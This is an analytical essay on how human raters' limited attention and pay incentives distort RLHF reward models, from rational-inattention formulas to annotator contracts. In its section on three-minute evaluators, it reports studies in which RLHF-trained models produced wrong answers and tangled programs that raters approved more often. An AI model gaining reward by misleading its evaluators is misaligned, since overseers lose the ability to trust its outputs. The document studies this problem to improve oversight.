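The formula describes someone choosing a point on a continuous scale, so it suits ratings better than two-way comparisons. In Matějka and McKay's rule for choosing between options, a person can ask directly which answer is better overall, and no quality loses weight relative to another. Raters can't do that, because they have to read for tone and check facts separately, with different amounts of effort. Fitted weight is proportional to attention as long as raters inspect qualities separately, but the exact values of a_i depend on the formula.

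### How training widens the gap

The developer then trains the chatbot to raise 0.5 × accuracy + 0.8 × polish. If the chatbot can improve both equally easily, training still achieves about 85% of the benefit that the right weights would give for the same amount of drift.

Training does harm when polish and accuracy compete, for example when an answer sounds better without a necessary warning. If each added unit of polish removes a unit of accuracy, the score rises by 0.3 each time while the true value falls by 1, so a developer who watches only the score would think the answers were steadily improving.

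Testing the reward model on comparisons the developer set aside may not reveal the problem, because raters neglected accuracy in those comparisons too. Liu and colleagues add that a reward model can be accurate on average and still give training the wrong signal. The chatbot moves towards answers whose scores are too high, including kinds that raters rarely or never compared. A common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, which reduces errors peculiar to one model but not an error that all of them learned from the same raters.

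New comparisons of the trained chatbot's answers could correct the weights or distort them further. If the answers differ half as much in polish as before, attention to polish falls from 0.8 to 0.2 under the formula, and accuracy has more influence again. But if the remaining errors are harder to find and λ for accuracy rises from 6 to 8, raters stop checking accuracy altogether.

### Confident answers and missed errors

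Hosking and colleagues tested which faults affect ratings. One group of raters gave 900 texts an overall score, while other people marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The people marking errors also agreed more about refusals (0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

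General carelessness can't account for this, because raters did notice a fault that was visible at a glance. When the researchers showed them an answer written for a different request, raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time.

A low weight on facts could simply mean that raters cared little about them. The second experiment helps with this question because its main results come from people whom the researchers had asked to find factual errors. Hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or an assertive style. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves:

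| Style of the answers | Paid raters marked a factual error | The researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Paid raters marked errors about a fifth as often as Hosking and colleagues did in normal answers, less than a tenth as often in assertive ones, and more than half as often in cautious ones. The researchers based their percentages on at most about 60 answers per style and acknowledge that their judgments were not strictly unbiased. The style also changed the content, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

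Raters seem to have judged accuracy by their general impression instead of checking it. They marked more factual errors in answers written for the wrong request, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Raters may also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. The weight fitted to confidence would then reflect that inference as well as how much raters enjoy the tone, so a reward model could favour confidence even more than the attention formula implies.

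Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which one influenced the other. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Raters with a three-minute limit

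*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They saw a model's argument for one answer and could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

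The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
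|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After RLHF, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. Evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading task. For programs written after RLHF, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests. The errors had probably become harder to find. Incorrect programs from the trained model were more tangled and sometimes passed all the evaluators' tests. In the formula, λ for accuracy had risen.

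Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original study was not a realistic test of RLHF. They found from the code that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. The model being trained was given only a short extract, which was insufficient to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could gain reward mainly by sounding convincing. Some problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short.

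The researchers reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance but did not fall as the reward increased.

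Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. A reward model that isn't given the passage resembles a rater who ignores accuracy, so the original reading experiment is better evidence about that extreme case than about raters who check a little. The human results still show that people with limited time can miss more errors even when they try just as hard.

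### Longer answers

Length is harder to interpret than assertiveness because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which training on a reward model derived from Stack Exchange users' votes produced long, lower-quality answers.

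A longer answer usually contains more statements to check, so finding its errors takes more attention, and raters may also treat length as a sign of thoroughness. Both effects can favour a long answer with a mistake in the middle over a short one that is correct.

### Preference or inattention

A developer who finds that a reward model gives accuracy little weight can't tell from the comparisons whether raters failed to check accuracy or didn't value it. In the earlier example, a fitted weight of 0.5 came from a true weight of 2 and attention of 0.25. It could also come from a rater who checked every fact and gave accuracy a true weight of 0.5. If both raters treat polish the same way, a reward model fitted to either rater's comparisons ranks answers identically. The developer should correct the first rater's oversights but has no such reason to override the second rater's preferences.

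The problem remains even when a single number describes how burdensome a person finds attention. Under Matějka and McKay's rule, a rater who cares twice as much as another and finds checking twice as burdensome behaves exactly the same way.

More information about the answers can help. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe how the economist Andrew Caplin and others study rational inattention using data on how often people choose each option in each true state of the world. An ordinary preference dataset contains only the choices, so a developer would also have to establish independently which answers are accurate, then measure how much raters' choices change when the accurate answer changes.

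Raters' choices don't reveal how much they value accuracy unless the developer varies how hard it is to check. For example, the developer could give half the raters a verified list of each answer's errors. If those raters choose the accurate answer more often than the other half, the other half probably cared about accuracy but hadn't checked it.

Raters might also infer from the list what the developer wants them to value. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect among people who checked answers for errors before giving overall scores. Their scores were more closely related to the errors than those of people who had not seen the list of error types. Checking may have helped people notice errors, or persuaded them that errors should count.

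### Weighting comparisons by their reliability

Some developers try to correct for poor judgments by giving unreliable comparisons less influence. They add a reliability parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Raters with a high β nearly always choose the higher-scoring answer, and raters with a β of zero choose at random, so β plays the role of 1/λ. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison, but they can also estimate one for each rater. This helps when some raters make more mistakes than others, because the reward model then relies more on the careful ones. It doesn't correct for a quality that raters neglect, because β multiplies the whole difference between two answers and so can't raise the weight of accuracy relative to polish.

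*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each comparison. A language model sees the request, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced that choice. The higher this probability, the lower the β. A rater who avoids a common bias on a difficult question therefore keeps a high β, whereas a method that looked only at the question would discount every rater who answered it.

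Lowering β has a limited effect, because a comparison with any positive β still counts as evidence for the chosen answer. If three quarters of raters choose the worse of two answers, the better one gets the higher score only if β for the mistaken choices is less than a third of β for the correct ones. If five sixths choose the worse answer, it has to be less than a fifth.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke errors such as anchoring. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with a separate β for each comparison raised it to 67.6%. When the simulated raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the result with separate β values fell to 53.5%.

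The method worked only where the language model could detect the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, training with separate β values improved results by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four kinds that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the improvement was at most 1 point. The test used questions with known correct answers and no human raters.

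Applying this method to factual errors would require a language model that detects mistakes raters miss. If the developer has such a model, it may be simpler to show raters the mistakes before they choose. The method also relies on the language model to judge which preferences are biased, because the raters' choices don't settle that question. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic.

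Response times may also indicate how reliable a judgment is. Horter and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan that adjusts β for the difficulty of a comparison, using signs such as clicks and time spent. Very short times can identify raters who could not have read both answers. Longer times are ambiguous, as they were among the people who checked emissions tables. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after RLHF, but made more mistakes on the answers produced after it. A β based on time alone would have been the same for both sets of judgments.

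A simpler filter is to keep only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this for its tests of models, because people were less consistent when they called an answer only "slightly better". This removes many close calls and random mistakes, but it can keep errors that raters are confident about. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, evaluators in the reading task more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer.

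### Making accuracy easier to judge

Weighting raters by reliability can't restore a quality they didn't check, so developers may do better to change the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a proposal to give raters several rules and collect a separate preference for each one. The developer can then decide how much accuracy should count, instead of inferring it from overall choices. This still requires raters to judge accuracy well, and the raters who missed errors in assertive answers had been asked directly about facts.

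Helping raters check answers addresses the cause. In the example, cutting λ for accuracy from 6 to 3 raises attention from 0.25 to 0.625 and the fitted weight from 0.5 to 1.25. The more accurate, less polished answer then correctly scores higher, as it does whenever λ is below 4.8. A developer could provide sources beside each claim, a working test for each program or criticism from another AI system. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors. If the assistance is wrong, raters who trust it may check even less.

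## Raters who have no settled opinion

A rater who skims two answers may have a preference that a careful reading would reveal. Other raters read both answers closely and still have no opinion on the question. Survey researchers call the replies such people give non-attitudes.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described survey respondents who seemed to have no settled opinion. Interviewers had asked a group of Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on several issues a person's first answer poorly predicted the next. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers differed no more after four years than after two, whereas gradual changes of mind should have produced a larger difference over the longer period. The answers fitted a model in which a minority never changed their answer and everyone else answered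 as if tossing a coin. Critics such as Christopher Achen later replied that vague questions can make answers unstable even among people who do have opinions.

More time helps a hurried rater but not one who has no opinion to report. Under Matějka and McKay's rule for choices under rational inattention, if two options are worth the same to someone, their values cancel out and the person chooses each option at its usual rate, however little effort attention takes.

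Time may still help someone form an opinion. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a judgment that a person forms when asked. It depends on which considerations come to mind, so a different wording or setting can change it. For example, people sometimes choose one option over another but score the rejected one higher when they rate the two separately.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

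| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which varies with the context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A misunderstood task or scale, or an answer the rater didn't read | Fix the task or screen the raters |
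| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

To check whether a rater has a settled opinion, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, or reverse the order of the options. A rater with a settled opinion should give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues associate changes on repeated items with non-attitudes, changes after rewording with constructed preferences, and changes after reordering with satisficing.

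These tests catch only some kinds of satisficing. Suppose four raters compare the same two chatbot answers twice, and the developer counts how often they contradict themselves:

| Rater | Same pair again | Request reworded | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
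| Reads carefully and has a settled view | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reversing the order of two answers identifies raters who always pick the first one. Showing the same pair again identifies raters who choose at random, but it can't distinguish those who do so to save effort from those who have no opinion. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes both tests. Consistently neglecting accuracy in this way also distorts the weights in a reward model, so the tests miss a particularly harmful form of low effort.

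Another test, called measurement invariance, checks whether different groups understand a question the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Both can answer consistently, so a developer has to compare answers across groups or interview raters to find the difference. This test doesn't detect low effort either.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone can't explain their findings, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and content of the item. But attention checks mostly catch people who aren't reading at all. Effort can also vary with content, since a rater may see little point in thinking hard about a greeting.

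Repeating items is fairly cheap. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to tell most random raters from very consistent ones, but not from people with weak preferences. Someone who favours one answer three times out of four gives the same answer twice 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. With 20 repeats, chance alone often moves a rater's share of matching answers by 11 percentage points or more.

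### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). PRISM's 1,500 participants rated each chatbot reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number.

Among 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored replies to nearly identical messages, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and different replies can deserve different scores.

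The researchers then examined the 44 pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model. A reader could reasonably see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

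This breakdown depends largely on the researchers' judgment. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no reasonable preference about the content, so unsurprisingly all 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in that category. They also studied only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

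The ratings may not have been far apart in time, either. After the opening message of each conversation, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model side by side. A model replying twice to "Thank you" will often produce the same words, so some of the 44 pairs probably come from a single screen. Someone who scores two identical replies on the same screen 50 and 100 may have misread the task or handled the slider carelessly. Researchers need ratings from separate occasions to show that an opinion is unstable.

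### Weak preferences and changes of wording

Economists can also treat inconsistent answers as usable data about how strong a preference is. In random-utility models, the value a person places on an option varies from one occasion to the next, so someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for it. The Bradley-Terry formula represents this preference as a lead of 1.1 points.

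Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the model doesn't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes, or from answers that change with something irrelevant, such as the wording. The second dataset allows a partial test. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that, in their judgment, asked for essentially the same thing in different words:

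| Subject of both requests | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The requests about the app fit the random-utility view well. Many people changed their scores, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn almost the same thing from either wording. The reactor requests don't fit it, because the average moved by 15 points even though about as many people changed their scores by a large amount. A reward model would learn to treat one wording as safer than the other.

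Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common. In addition, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The lower-scoring reactor request was worded in terms of maximizing power output, which may have sounded less reckless to people who know little about reactors.

The objection that some raters have no settled opinion is weaker. If people without a preference choose at random, they shrink the differences in scores without reversing them, as careless raters do. They do more harm if they share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

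### Which way the ratings move

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. For this they used a different measure, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated requests, they calculated

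inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and treated the half with higher ratios as inconsistent.

They report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts average ratings by 13.2 points and changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Both figures overstate the filter's effect. The 13.2 points is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing the inconsistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

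The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, leaving out the inconsistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Leaving out the consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Even 11% is a lot, but Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so a more typical dataset would probably show fewer changes.

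The direction of the shift matters more than the amount of noise. The consistent half of the raters rated requests as more harmful, so removing the inconsistent half raises the average, and a chatbot trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more requests. Adding raters doesn't remove this difference. If consistent raters give a request an average of 55 and inconsistent raters give it 42, the overall average is 48.5 and the request counts as harmless, whether there are ten raters or ten thousand.

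The filter's value depends on whether the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues built their dataset from requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so careful raters should often give very different scores within a theme. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for dangerous instructions. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another scores them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90. If both raters' scores have a variance of 800 across the dataset, the first rater has a ratio of 1 and the second has a ratio of about 0.02. The filter would remove the first rater as inconsistent, although they may have paid more attention to what each request asked for.

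The filter may therefore favour people who condemn a whole topic over people who distinguish between requests. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and severity, since someone who accepts the harmless requests on a sensitive topic will have both a lower average and a higher ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering by this ratio would produce a better reward model.

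### Whom the filter removes

A filter meant to remove careless answers can also remove more people from some groups than from others. In PluriHarms, men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings. The filter removes people who give lower ratings, so it might remove more of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 97 of the raters and found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Education made hardly any difference. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, the opposite of what one would expect from the harm ratings.

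But a small difference in the ratio can still matter when a filter removes half the raters. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, which could be due to chance. If this estimate is right, though, a cut at the median would remove roughly 59% of women and 41% of men, because the ratio varied so little between people. A developer should check who is left after filtering, even when no trait predicts the ratio well.

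The filter also removes a point of view, because the people it excludes are on average more permissive, whatever their backgrounds. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to judge whether this is acceptable. If raters are meant to apply the developer's standards, the developer may overrule or replace raters who don't follow them. If raters provide evidence about a fact, the developer can exclude people whose judgments are unreliable. But if raters have a say because they represent the public, or if the developer wants to measure what the community thinks, removing the more permissive half undermines the reason for asking them.

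### Letting people say they have no opinion

A developer could avoid some of this filtering by letting people say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and suggest recording how often people use it, because frequent use may mean the item is ambiguous.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "no opinion" option. Many expected it to remove the pressure on people without opinions to invent one. Satisficing theory predicts that it will also tempt people who do have opinions to skip the work of reporting them. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, compares these predictions using nine experiments in three household surveys.

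The "no opinion" option was most attractive to people with the least education and to those who put little effort into the interview. People also chose it more often later in a survey, and when they answered in secret rather than aloud. Leaving it out did not lower the quality of the answers, which the researchers judged by their consistency over time and their response to a change in the question. If most people who chose "no opinion" had lacked one, forcing them to answer should have added many unstable answers. Many of them therefore probably had an opinion to report.

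Many survey organizations now leave out the "no opinion" option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) questions the conventional view that the option mainly encourages people to satisfice, or settle for an easy answer, though it accepts that some will. It also notes that the evidence published in 2002 came from face-to-face and telephone interviews conducted around 1990. Paid raters work without an interviewer and may judge hundreds of similar items, so they could be more tempted to choose the option to save effort.

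In a rating task, "these answers are equally good" and "I can't judge" mean different things. A tie is a judgment about the answers that a developer can train on, while "I can't judge" describes the rater, who may lack the necessary knowledge. A single button for both would mix the two, along with replies from people who didn't want to read the answers.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Twenty have no preference, and 60 of the other 80 prefer answer A. If everyone has to choose and those without a preference pick at random, A gets about 70% of the votes. If only those 20 press an "unsure" button, A gets 75%, its true share among people with a preference. If half of the other 80 also press it to save effort, A still gets about 75% as long as that half is random, but the result is less precise because it comes from only 40 people.

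The damage is greater if raters use the no-preference button mainly when errors are hard to find. Those comparisons drop out of the training data, and the reward model learns mostly from pairs that are easy to judge. Forced choices on hard pairs are noisy, but they still contain some information if raters do even slightly better than chance.

The survey evidence therefore supports asking raters for their preference first and then how strong it is, so that answering "unsure" doesn't reduce how much they have to read. A developer can also identify ties without offering a tie button. In one analysis of PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of 5 points on the slider. A separate "can't judge" option still makes sense for questions that require expertise. Asking raters to explain why they chose it might deter misuse, but the filter-question experiments suggest that some would then guess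 to avoid explaining.

Developers could test whether an "unsure" button discourages judgments that raters are able to make. They could give the button to a random half of their raters and include pairs in which one answer contains a known error. If raters with the button often press it on these pairs, while those without it usually find the error, the button is discouraging such judgments.

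## Companies that cannot see how hard their annotators work

A company that buys labels can count them, but it can't see how carefully anyone made them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the company) hires an agent (the annotator) whose effort is hidden. The company can therefore base pay only on what it observes, such as the number of finished tasks or the score on a test. Because the annotator does the careful work while the company gets most of the benefit, the annotator is tempted to do less, which economists call "moral hazard".

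Companies can't reliably judge an annotator's effort by checking the results. An odd choice between two chatbot answers may come from carelessness or from a different taste. Developers also pool the labels of many people, so a fault in the trained chatbot doesn't show which annotator was careless.

### Golden questions and a bonus

A golden question is a question with a known answer that the company hides among ordinary ones. Google was testing its search raters this way by 2017. Raters whose answers were too far off could work only one hour a day until their scores improved, according to an Ars Technica investigation quoted in Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017).

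Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, work out what happens when a bonus depends on such a test. In one version of their model, the annotator chooses an effort level θ between 0 and 1, which is the share of comparisons they judge carefully. On the rest they pick at random. The arrangement has four steps:

1. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark.
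2. The annotator chooses θ, weighing a better chance of the bonus against the extra effort.
3. The company looks at the annotator's answers to n golden questions and finds the value of θ that makes those answers most probable.
4. The company pays the bonus if this estimate reaches the pass mark.

An annotator who judges a share θ of items carefully and picks at random on the rest answers a golden question correctly with probability (1 + θ)/2, because half of random picks are right. Suppose the pass mark is 85%, which is the average score of someone who judges 70% of items carefully.

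| Items judged carefully | Chance of the bonus, 20 golden questions | Chance of the bonus, 100 golden questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41% | 13% |
| 80% | 87% | 96% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An annotator who judges 80% of items carefully has a 13% risk of missing the bonus with 20 test questions and a 4% risk with 100. If the annotator never changed their effort, this risk would fall exponentially as the company added questions. But a more accurate test also makes it safer to do less. With 100 questions, judging every item carefully would raise this annotator's chance of the bonus by only four percentage points, so a sensible annotator reduces their effort towards the level needed to pass. The company can raise the pass mark to prevent this, but some careful annotators will then miss the bonus through bad luck.

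Most people dislike risk and want higher average pay for bearing it, so bad luck raises the company's costs. Liu, Cai and colleagues compare the company's result with the one it would get if it could see θ and pay for it directly. With a bonus contract, the loss from hidden effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. If that formula held exactly, going from 10 golden questions to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

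In theory, pay that rises steadily with the number of correct answers does better than a pass mark. With n golden questions, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many questions cut it to a tenth. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) that no contract can improve on this rate. However, a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort it gets. Both results depend on annotators disliking risk. If they didn't, a single golden question would be enough in this theory.

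### What makes a good test item

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for golden questions from their model. Each question must have a clear answer, because a company cannot judge effort from a question that divides careful people evenly. It must also look like the other items, or annotators will be careful only on the tests. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions, since a small set leaves the system open to cheating.

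To find suitable items, they took the pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two answers in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. For the others, the same two pairs included an instruction to select a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

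| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other items, those who passed | Accuracy on other items, those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Says which answer to select | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points against 7, but this is weak evidence with only 45 people in each group. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the trial can't show whether the bonus made people more careful. In the experiment with emissions tables, a bonus with a much smaller expected value did not improve accuracy.

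A more serious weakness is that a reward model is likely to be most certain about easy pairs. The model of effort treats a careless annotator as choosing at random, but someone who skims will get most easy pairs right. Golden questions chosen by the reward model's certainty therefore catch people who aren't reading, but are much less likely to catch people who judge an answer's style and skip the facts.

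### Repeated items and agreement with others

Many comparisons have no answer that a company could know in advance and check annotators against. The company can instead run an audit, in which an expert judges a sample of the same pairs and the company counts how often the annotator agrees. Audits reveal little about an annotator's effort when the choice is close. If careful people, experts included, prefer answer A 60% of the time, a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 52% of such pairs, and someone who picks at random agrees on 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 audited pairs to judge one annotator reliably. A company with enough money to audit every annotator this way could instead pay the experts to do the labelling.

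They propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. The probability of giving the same answer both times is

P(same answer) = ½ + θ(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how often careful people are inconsistent. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats their answer 95% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%. For annotators with θ = 0.8, one repeated pair then contains about as much information about effort as a thousand audited pairs that split opinion 60 to 40. Differences in taste don't matter, because the company compares each person only with themselves.

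But paying annotators for consistency gives them a reason to adopt a simple rule, such as always picking the longer answer. The company can't detect this by showing them the same pair of answers again, because the rule leads to the same choice each time.

A company can also pay annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's, a method called peer prediction. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons. It assumes that preferences are roughly transitive, so that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. Under its bonuses and penalties, each annotator does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. Annotators also earn more when everyone is honest than in any other stable arrangement where they all use the same strategy.

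Peer prediction often guarantees only that honest people get the highest score on average. A bonus for reaching a high pass mark can undo the incentive to be honest, because someone with a lower but more variable score may reach that mark more often. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore require that honesty give the best chance of reaching every possible score. They found that no existing scheme naturally achieves this without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does for questions with two possible answers.

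Raters can give an honest opinion without checking the answers carefully. If most raters judge answers by length or confidence, a rater who does the same will agree with them. One who spends ten minutes finding a factual error may be the only person to choose the correct answer and may lose money for disagreeing.

### When paying for one task harms another

The factual error is an example of a more general problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduced it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to focus on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

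In one version of their model, a worker spends time t₁ on a task that nobody can measure and t₂ on one that the employer can measure, at least roughly. The burden of the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. People will work up to a certain amount without extra reward. The employer pays

wage = α × measured performance + β,

and the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task completely.

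If α is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If α is above zero, each minute moved to the measured task raises the worker's pay without extra effort, so t₁ falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even for workers who don't mind risk.

Suppose an annotator on an hourly wage will spend six minutes on each pair and, as instructed, uses four to check facts and two to judge tone. The company then adds a bonus for golden questions that test only tone. In this model, the annotator moves all six minutes to tone and perhaps adds a seventh. Scores on the golden questions rise, but the labels get worse because the annotator no longer checks facts, even if they work harder overall. A reward model trained on these labels would give accuracy even less weight than before.

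The conclusion is this extreme because every minute spent on one task is taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding a measurable task is more worthwhile when doing that task makes the other one easier. Reading both answers properly helps annotators judge tone and notice mistakes, so golden questions that get people to read are probably useful. Looking up a drug dose on another website takes time from everything else, and a bonus for easy questions discourages it.

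A company can reduce the distortion by paying experts to verify the difficult facts in some pairs and hiding those pairs among the golden questions. It can also split the job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest. One person would do the easily measured work for performance pay, and another would check facts for a fixed wage.

### Piece rates and time limits

Many companies pay mainly for speed, which is the easiest thing to measure. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes platforms that pay data workers by the task and the spread of gig-style terms to doctors and lawyers. Under a piece rate, an annotator who takes twice as long to check each answer earns half as much per hour.

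A time limit has a similar effect on people with hourly pay. In September 2025, the Guardian reported on the raters who assess Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. They earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. One worker had dozens of tasks a day, with roughly ten minutes for each, according to Briefly's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. At those wages, ten minutes of checking costs about $2.70 to $3.50. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

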